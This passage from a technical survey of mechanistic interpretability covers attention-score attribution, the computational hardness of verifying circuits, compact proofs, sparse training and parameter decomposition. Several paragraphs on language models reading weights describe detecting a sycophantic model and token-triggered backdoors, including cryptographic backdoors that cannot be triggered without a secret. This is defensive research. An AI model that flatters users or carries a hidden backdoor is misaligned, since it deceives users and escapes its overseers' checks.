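The researchers found two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the preceding "Aunt" because a feature for first names on the query side matches a feature for titles on the key side. This marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads match names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally". When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt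 names instead.

This resembles the induction mechanism from the small models, but it matches meanings as well as exact tokens and is spread over many heads. The researchers had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get the effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads make up for the ones that stop attending.

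The number of paths through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, even with cross-layer transcoders. To find which heads mattered, Kamath and colleagues therefore described the residual stream with a new set of features at every layer. Each edge then spans only one layer, so it cannot pass through a chain of heads. However, this makes steps through an MLP nonlinear, so the explanation of those steps may hold only very close to the prompt studied.

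A head also gives less attention to one position when another has a higher score. The method shows the scores at every position but doesn't automatically identify which competing scores were important.

One of their findings is visible in the weights. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model used one set of heads that responds when two things fit together and another that responds when they don't. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the first set and mostly negative for the second. The model seemed to use the same heads to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A reader could calculate these signs without any text, but the researchers found the heads by using prompts.

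### Fewer terms per attention score

Other researchers have looked for shorter descriptions of the scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits them into a few interpretable parts without training a sparse autoencoder. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used the singular value decomposition of W_QK, which rewrites the score as

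σ₁(x_q · u₁)(v₁ · x_k) + σ₂(x_q · u₂)(v₂ · x_k) + …

The numbers σ and the directions u and v depend only on the weights. Each term pairs one direction on the query side with one on the key side, so there are far fewer terms than pairs of features. On a given prompt, the method removes what earlier components wrote along these directions, starting with the most important, until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The method measures attention after the competition between positions, so it includes the effect that Kamath and colleagues could not pick out automatically.

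On the task of identifying who receives an object, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. Automatic descriptions did better than chance for 63% of edges in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues say this test only separates signal from noise and doesn't measure how good the descriptions are.

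The circuit also differed between versions of the same task. In GPT-2 Small, it depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M, on small changes in wording. An explanation derived from one prompt may therefore not hold when the prompt is rephrased.

The model itself can also be trained to use fewer connections. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further with a penalty on the number of connections between positions. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, with a loss of about 3.50 instead of 3.48. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a loss of about 2.29 instead of 2.25.

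In the sparse GPT-2, an average edge in an attribution graph depended on 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for most of the link from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Sparsity therefore makes explanations of individual prompts much shorter, but attention still cannot be read from the weights alone because the remaining connections depend on the text.

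### Longer paths and growing errors

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths between features. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Both had 10 million features.

Shorter paths are easier to follow and less likely to pass through a transcoder error, which leaves a gap in the explanation. In one comparison, features and tokens rather than errors supplied about 80% of the influence at each step with the cross-layer transcoder and 78% with per-layer ones. But the share of influence that reached the output without passing through any error was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with the per-layer ones. Path length probably explains most of this difference. With path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 steps, the expected shares are about 60% (0.80^2.3)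 and 40% (0.78^3.7).

The model may actually perform some of the steps that cross-layer transcoders hide. In many models, including this one, the magnitude of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Normalization divides by this magnitude, so anything an early layer wrote fades unless later layers strengthen it. The chain of Copenhagen features that the cross-layer transcoder merged could be strengthening an earlier signal in this way.

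Errors also build up along a path. When Ameisen and colleagues compared their substitute with the original model, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 after one layer and fell over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error after one layer, but the errors of the largest ones built up slightly faster. A claim that one feature affects another a layer or two later is therefore much more reliable than a claim about a chain that crosses most of the network.

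### How much of the network one prediction needs

The number of possible paths would matter less if each prediction used only a few. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured this in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They treated each step of the calculation at each token position as an edge. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads has 5,022,103 edges for a text of 100 tokens.

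Working backwards from the final prediction, they repeatedly added the edge that contributed the largest share of its target's input. They then set all the other edges to zero and compared the remaining network's predictions with the full model's. They did this for several thousand Wikipedia passages, with the remaining network at 26 different sizes.

About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. In the 100-token example, that would be about 5,000 edges. About 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the total probability, and going beyond 60% took roughly ten times as many edges. Predictions generally needed more edges when the model was uncertain or the predicted word was rare, although the link with uncertainty was weak (average correlation 0.22).

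Kervadec and colleagues chose edges by size rather than by testing their effects, so a better method might find smaller subgraphs. Setting edges to zero can also put the network into states that never occur in normal use. Even so, the results suggest that the top prediction needs only a small part of the network, while the full set of probabilities depends on much more.

A small subgraph can still contain many paths. If only five heads remain in each of 12 layers, there are 6¹² paths, or about 2.2 billion. The subgraph also changes with the input. At the 0.1% size, two random passages shared only about half of all the heads and other components that either used.

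## How hard it is to check an explanation from weights alone

To confirm from the weights alone that a small circuit or a short list of paths explains a network correctly, we have to show that no input contradicts the explanation. In the worst case this is intractable, even for a network with a single hidden layer.

### Logic puzzles made of neurons

Suppose an explanation implies that a network's output never exceeds 10 when its first input is negative. A single counterexample would make the explanation wrong. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied how to search for such counterexamples by checking whether any input to a ReLU network meets a given list of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs.

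They argued that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick, but nobody has a fast method that always finds one. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe that it doesn't exist.

The argument builds a logic puzzle called 3-SAT out of neurons. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of clauses, such as:

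(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. "Not A" is then 1 − A. A clause with parts p, q and r needs one ReLU neuron:

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

This gives 0 if all three parts are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the clauses, so its output is 3 only if all three hold. For example, the output is 3 when only B and C are true, but 2 when only A and C are true, because the second clause fails. Asking whether the network can output 3 is therefore the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

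A network's inputs can be any real numbers, which creates a loophole. Setting every variable to ½ satisfies every clause of any puzzle, because the three parts then add up to 1.5. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these neurons let some of them through. They repaired the proof by requiring

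ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0

for each input x, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays hard when every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number.

The problem is hard because ReLU neurons can be on or off in so many patterns. Within any one pattern, finding a suitable input is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly, so the whole problem is tractable if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

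Trained networks can be much easier to check than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network has about 10⁹⁰ possible on/off patterns of neurons, but the program could ignore many of the neurons instead of checking every pattern. It proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

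### Which questions about circuits are tractable

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, carried out a similar analysis for circuits. They treated a circuit as a subset of an MLP's neurons and compared questions about a single known input with questions about all possible inputs:

| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
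| Can a circuit of at most k neurons reproduce the output on its own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and includes at least one neuron it can't do without? | Tractable | Unknown |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. In coNP problems, a "no" answer is quick to check, rather than a "yes" answer as in NP. Most computer scientists believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than both.

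The first row shows why an explanation for all inputs is much harder to find than one for a single input. For a single input, we can test a proposed circuit by running it and the full network once each. For all inputs, we have to show that the two never differ, which is the kind of problem Katz and colleagues studied, and we have to repeat this hard check for every candidate circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data often fail on other inputs.

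The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. No efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size, under any of the five kinds of approximation studied.

The question in the last row is tractable because it requires much less. We can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before that change still works and needs the last neuron we removed, but it may also contain many neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time if the behaviour barely changes, is suited to finding this kind of circuit. This would explain why the method often produces interesting circuits that are neither minimal nor faithful on new inputs.

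For weight-based reading, the "all inputs" column is the important one, and it contains no question known to be tractable.

If NP-complete problems are intractable, these results rule out an efficient method that works on every network. They do not show that the networks we train are hard cases. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the problem easier, but say the evidence so far is against it, because circuit searches often give unfaithful or inconsistent results. This evidence is fairly weak, since a poor search method could give such results even on an easy network. An explanation can also be useful without being the smallest one.

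### Turning an explanation into a proof

A more direct test is to explain a trained network and see how much the explanation lets us prove about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 transformers trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP or normalization. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of sequences.

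The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If a sequence contains 60, 59 and two much smaller numbers, the 60 gets about 77% of the attention. The head's output-value table copies every number correctly except roughly the seven smallest, and fewer than 0.02% of sequences contain only those numbers.

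A proof in this study consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is the amount of arithmetic the program does. A good explanation should allow a short proof whose number is close to the true accuracy.

The longest proof needs no explanation. It runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers.

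A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on sequences such as (60, 12, 12, 7) and (60, 3, 3, 7), it must also be right on the mixed sequence (60, 12, 3, 7). The program therefore needs to check only sequences that contain at most one number besides the largest and the last. This takes about four million times less arithmetic and still proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

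Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They rely on the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. The program can then group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst of them is present.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
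| Small numbers treated as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with a simplified attention table | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Same, with the direct path from input to output also simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Same, with cheaper simplifications of both | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last three proofs simplify more of the model but don't reduce the total arithmetic much. All three still require multiplying out the output-value table, because Gross and colleagues could not find a shorter way to describe how the head copies.

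The result depends heavily on how the program combines worst cases. Suppose two parts of a model depend on the same number. For one value of that number they contribute 10 and −10, and for another they both contribute 0. Their sum is always 0, but adding each part's lowest value gives −10. We can avoid this by moving the second part's average for each value of the shared number into the first part before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

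Better explanations gave better proofs. Among proofs of similar length, the proved accuracy was usually closer to the true accuracy when the model's attention table was closer to the simple "larger numbers get more attention" pattern. The results also show that a convincing explanation can be incomplete. The short proofs based on "attend to the largest number and copy it" leave about 30 percentage points of accuracy unproved, even though that explanation seems to describe these models fully.

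### Small errors that add up

Much of the missing accuracy comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. A proof has to assume these take whatever values would lower accuracy the most.

The attention table is a product of several matrices, and replacing the whole table with its one dominant pattern causes only a small error. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying them, but its error bound would then have to cover the worst way the separate errors could combine. Gross and colleagues found that this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing useful.

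The gap grows quickly with depth. Suppose each number in a layer is a sum of 1,024 numbers from the layer before, with weights of 1/32 or −1/32, and each input has an error of 0.01. If the errors are unrelated they partly cancel, so the typical error after one layer is still 0.01. In the worst case they all push the same way, and the error is 0.32. Bounding each layer separately multiplies the worst case by 32 every time:

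| Layers | Typical error | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 0.01 | about 10,500 |

The true worst case is probably much smaller, because the same errors can't do the most damage to every number at once. But proving this requires knowing how the errors are related, and they may have no pattern beyond their individual values. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. Interference weights would produce many such errors in a language model.

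One proposal is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. This would make proofs far easier to scale, but as with interference, an attacker could choose an input that makes the errors add up instead of cancelling.

### Proofs for networks with MLPs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended these proofs to networks trained on algebraic operations, such as combining two ways of reordering five objects, and used them to compare explanations. The paper's own explanation gave shorter proofs of higher accuracy than earlier explanations did, so proofs can help to show which explanation is more complete.

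Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed a ReLU layer in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Their main model has 512 neurons and adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. It represents numbers as angles on a circle. The MLP receives the cosine and sine of half the angle that represents the sum, and has to double that half-angle. Earlier researchers knew that it did so only from running the MLP on every input.

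Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds most strongly at its own angle φ and writes in a direction given by almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their outputs approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, k sets how fast the angle changes, and φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The model multiplies it by a factor that depends on a − b, and combines the terms for several values of k. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles in an estimate of the area under a curve.

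A standard formula bounds the error of such an estimate using only the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. The check therefore goes through the neurons once, instead of running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. It also avoids the problem of on/off patterns, because the formula covers all the neurons together.

Yip and colleagues count a proof as informative if the maximum error is smaller than the quantity they are estimating, which is a weak standard. They met that standard and found the same structure in another 150 models. This shows that ReLU neurons do not always prevent a short proof. But the task has an exact formula, and the models have fixed attention patterns. It is hard to see how the same method could work for a layer that stores thousands of unrelated facts.

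*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid having to find a new formula for each network. A crosscoder is similar to a transcoder, but uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model's loss on a dataset. To compute the maximum error at each layer, the proof multiplies the previous layer's maximum error by the most that the layer could stretch it, then adds the layer's own error.

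For each neuron in an MLP, the proof keeps only the feature that contributes most and counts the rest as error. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, this feature supplied on average only 30% of the total size of the contributions. Training the crosscoder with an extra penalty raised the share to 60% and barely reduced reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, keeping only the top feature for each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with a suitable penalty, compared with 10% without the extra penalty.

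The proofs gave useful limits within a single MLP layer, but the errors were still too large to do so for the whole model. Even a successful proof of this kind would cover only the chosen dataset.

### Language models as readers of weights

Researchers still have to find an explanation before they can prove anything, and in autumn 2026 several tested whether language models could find one. Claude Opus 5.5 found copying heads in small transformers, which is the clearest case of a language model recovering a mechanism. Kundu also gave Claude the weights of other networks, with more mixed results.

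Claude correctly labelled all ten untrained networks as untrained. It also read four networks that play Atari games, each with 13,586 weights, and named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. These networks take the console's 128 bytes of memory as input, and published lists show which byte stores each object's position. Claude could therefore combine real information about which bytes mattered with knowledge of the games.

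Without such clues, it tended to guess. In 47 of 56 runs on networks trained on simple control problems, it named the standard problem with the same number of inputs and outputs, even though Kundu had padded the networks to hide their original shapes.

Claude did better on a task with much larger networks. Kundu trained pairs of 270-million-parameter language models, one honest and one that told users what they wanted to hear. Claude identified the second model from the weights in all six attempts. GPT-6 Astra had failed a similar test in all four attempts until Takehi and colleagues gave it attention patterns.

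In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested more sharply whether Claude was reading the weights or recognizing a familiar network. Ahmed gave Claude image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and did not let it run code. Claude recognized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found a pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude still found the same two groups at their new positions, but it named the classes using the original order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.

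Other answers also reflected familiar datasets. Claude said that all three networks trained on fast-food photographs had learned CIFAR-10. It mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and labelled one output "frog" because of a feature that responds most strongly to trees. Even after Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer, Claude's best guess was CIFAR-10, though its stated confidence fell from 90% to 45%.

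Ahmed concludes that Claude did accurate calculations on the first and last layers and filled in the rest from memory. Most of these results come from single runs. The lack of tools probably also matters, since Claude found the copying heads in sessions where it could multiply matrices with code.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) give more direct evidence for this in *Weight Oracles*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to use the weights of small transformers, each with about 2,000 parameters, to predict their outputs. When the language model had to simulate an MLP block in one step, its accuracy stayed at 45%, a level it could reach without using the MLP's weights. Accuracy on new transformers reached 99% when the language model handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code applied the nonlinear functions and normalization. In this case, the language model could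 read the weights but could not combine the steps by itself.

They also trained a reader to find backdoors triggered by a particular token. Although they trained it only on harmless defects, it gave a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93% of the time. Across a wider range of backdoors, including some designed to avoid detection, the figure was 81%. At a setting that caught 94% of the simpler backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean models. If ten models in a thousand had these simpler backdoors, an auditor would get about nine correct warnings and 198 false ones at that setting.

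Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the reader seems to have relied on statistical signs of a backdoor, such as unusually strong attention weights, rather than computing how each backdoor operates. The ability to calculate what a network does apparently did little to help detect backdoors, since starting from the model that had learned to simulate transformers lowered detection from 81% to 73%.

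### What a better reader could change

Language models could greatly reduce the work of reading weights. Kundu's ten experiments cost about $83 in total, while a person could spend years on the tables of a single attention head. Researchers have also had to write compact proofs by hand for each model and task. A language model could suggest a mechanism and write the proof. An ordinary program could then check the proof, so a guess based on a familiar dataset would waste some computing time but could not pass as a proved result.

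Worst-case complexity also limits language models, because they are programs that do a limited amount of calculation. If no efficient method solves every NP-complete problem, a language model can't do so either. A model that reads weights better than people do may find short proofs they have missed, but some true explanations may have no short proof. For these, even the shortest proof may take about as much work as trying every input.

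People can also create hard cases on purpose. Kabra and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Draguns and colleagues, who used cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient method can trigger without knowing the secret input. A language model that read the weights of a backdoored model might detect something unusual, but it could not work out the trigger without breaking the cryptography.

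## Training or re-expressing weights so that they can be read

Researchers can also try to make a network's weights easier to read before interpreting them. They can train a model with so few connections that a person can follow them, or take an ordinary trained model and rewrite each weight matrix as a sum of simpler pieces.

### Training with most weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after each training step. They started with all the weights and gradually lowered the number allowed to be nonzero over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points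 in the model. A separate table stored how often each token follows another, so the sparse weights didn't need to encode this.

In an ordinary transformer, rotating the residual stream along with the weights that read from and write to it leaves the output unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. Limiting the number of nonzero weights makes the choice of coordinates matter. If a neuron's input weights are (1, 0), rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes them to about (0.71, 0.71), which takes two nonzero weights instead of one. Training under this limit therefore favors keeping each concept on as few coordinates as possible.

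In the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the method's big advantage is that the remaining connections are certain to be sparse and free of interference weights. This assumes that each neuron and coordinate represents one feature. The paper reports that on harder tasks, concepts still spread over several neurons or coordinates that are also used for other purposes. A weight that helps with one purpose could interfere with another.

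### A circuit with nine weights

To find the part of a model that performs a task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tests in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some code. For each test, they searched for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The units were neurons, attention channels (single coordinates of a head's queries, keys or values), and the points where a component reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code.

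One test asks whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit for it has nine weights, in two stages:

- In the first MLP, two neurons use six weights to turn the opening mark into two signals on the residual stream. One signal is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head uses the other three weights. One reads the first signal, so that the head attends to the opening mark. Another reads the second signal, which the head copies. The last writes the copied signal at the current position, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

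The head's query hardly depends on the text. Replacing it with a constant raised the loss on ordinary code by only 0.000026 nats.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could trace so few connections without any examples of the task. They are less hopeful about a second circuit, which determines whether a list should end with one bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 connections, and the parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

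Even so, the second circuit let Gao and colleagues predict failures. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in 10 tokens. They therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the complete model did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets. They still needed examples of the task to find the circuit.

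### What sparse training costs

Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights don't fit into the dense blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not close the gap, because the chips would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. The researchers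 don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading models.

They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. They propose training bridged models only on important kinds of text, such as text involving deception. This would take less computing than covering everything a model does.

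Sparsity can also apply to the connections between learned features rather than to the model's own weights. Jacobian sparse autoencoders (Farnik et al., 2025) train features so that each later feature responds to changes in only a few earlier ones. This does not change the original model, but the responses are rates of change at a particular input, so they do not give a fixed list of connections.

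### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with small two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The sparse versions had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. Their circuits were again smaller than a dense model's on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but several tests suggested that they did not show what the models were doing.

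One task was to continue a sentence such as "when mia was at the park" with the right pronoun. Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense ones, "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, using about 30 units compared with about 10 for the real task. Since the search can find a circuit for behaviour the model doesn't have, it may also find the wrong circuit for the model's real behaviour.

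Another task was to predict the pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full model must have matched the first name, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Many of the circuits used the second name instead and were almost always wrong when the genders were the same.

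Some units also changed roles. One unit was active on men's names in the full model but on women's names in the circuit. In another circuit, an attention head that attended strongly to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over the text.

Normalization was one reason the search found circuits that were too small. Removing most of the units shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization step divides by a smaller number. If the stream is a fifth of its usual size, the remaining units have five times their usual effect on the logits. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. On same-gender sentences, the new circuits matched the full model better for one model but worse for another, so normalization was only part of the problem.

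Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori's search also differed from the original by setting removed units to zero instead of to their averages. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 units. The results therefore don't show that the nine-weight circuit is wrong. Gao and colleagues supported that circuit with other tests, including one in which removing such circuits from the full model badly damaged its performance. But they acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests of faithfulness.

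### Describing weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model was trained on, rather than on a chosen task.

For each weight in a random sample from the MLP layers, they set it to zero and ran the model on a body of text. They measured how much the predictions changed at each token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. They then showed a language model the places where the predictions changed most, and it wrote about 100 short programs, each meant to identify those places from the nearby tokens.

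Two scores measure how well a program works. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns when the weight is restored only where the program says it matters. Inverse is the share that returns when the weight is restored everywhere else. With L for the model's normal loss, L₀ for its loss without the weight and L_f for its loss with the weight restored only where the program f says so,

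recovery = 1 − (L_f − L) / (L₀ − L)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only on the tokens the program selects lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to just 2.009, so inverse is 0.1. A program passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it selects no more than half of all tokens.

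A program can pass by luck on the text that the language model used to write it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each one on new text, and for their "robust" rate they required it to do reliably well across ten further samples:

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
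| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed the robust test. Some descriptions of weights were more precise than a description of the whole neuron would be. For example, one neuron in the Python model was active on numbers, and some of its nine input weights mattered for one-digit numbers while others mattered for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

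The difference between sparse and dense models is clear, and it remained when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the pass mark or the language model that wrote the programs. The absolute rates are less certain, since changing the language model moved some by up to 30 percentage points. The rates may also be too low, because the programs could only check nearby tokens and would miss, for instance, a weight that matters whenever the text is about a person.

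Even in the best model, 85% of nonzero weights had no robust description. The descriptions that passed cover only when a weight matters and not what it does, and finding them requires running the model on text. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but this test does not show that anyone could describe them from the weights alone.

### Splitting trained weights into components

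Parameter decomposition tries to find readable parts in a model that somebody has already trained in the usual way. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, introduced the first version. It looks for a set of components that meet three conditions:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them for any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible.

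The first condition alone leaves many possible answers. In the notation below, each component is a column vector times a row vector. It reads along the row and writes along the column. The matrix that leaves a two-dimensional vector unchanged can be split in either of these ways:

(1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) + (0, 1)ᵀ(0, 1)

½(1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1)

If the network's inputs always lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one component for each input, while the second needs both. If the inputs lie along (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split is better for the same reason. The matrix is the same in both cases, so choosing between the splits requires data. Parameter decomposition therefore explains a network in terms of its weights, but it isn't strictly a way of reading the weights alone.

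There have been three main versions:

1. **Attribution-based.** In the 2025 paper, each component is a full set of weights for the whole network. For each input, the method estimates how much each component matters, adds up the few most important ones and runs the network again with only their sum. Training adjusts the components so that this second run gives the original output, while other penalties keep the total equal to the original weights and keep each component simple. Each component takes as much memory as the entire network, which limits the method to small ones.
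2. **Stochastic.** *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, splits each matrix into subcomponents that read one direction and write one direction, like those in the example. A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and the output should stay the same. A subcomponent with importance 1 is always left intact, and one with importance 0 can be reduced by any amount.
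3. **Adversarial.** Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the multipliers that damage the output most, within the same limits. They call the method VPD. It also has an extra penalty on subcomponents that the network needs often, to discourage it from merging unrelated functions into one.

The later versions require the network to work when any subset of the unimportant subcomponents is removed, not only when all of them are. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to a logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only checks complete removal could discard them. Removing one shifts the logit by 5, so both count as important under the stricter test. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition likewise commented on Drori's post that, with enough units to choose from, a search can get almost any result by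 removing units that cancel in the right way.

### From toy models to a language model

In toy models where researchers already know the mechanisms, parameter decomposition has recovered ones that span several neurons or layers and act on features in superposition. It has also found the induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial copying task.

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. They compared the loss with different sets of subcomponents, and checked how far through its own training the original model had reached the same loss:

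| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important subcomponents therefore reproduce a model at a much earlier stage of training. Transcoders did worse than VPD when each method used its usual training objective, but VPD's clear lead disappeared when all the methods used the same objectives.

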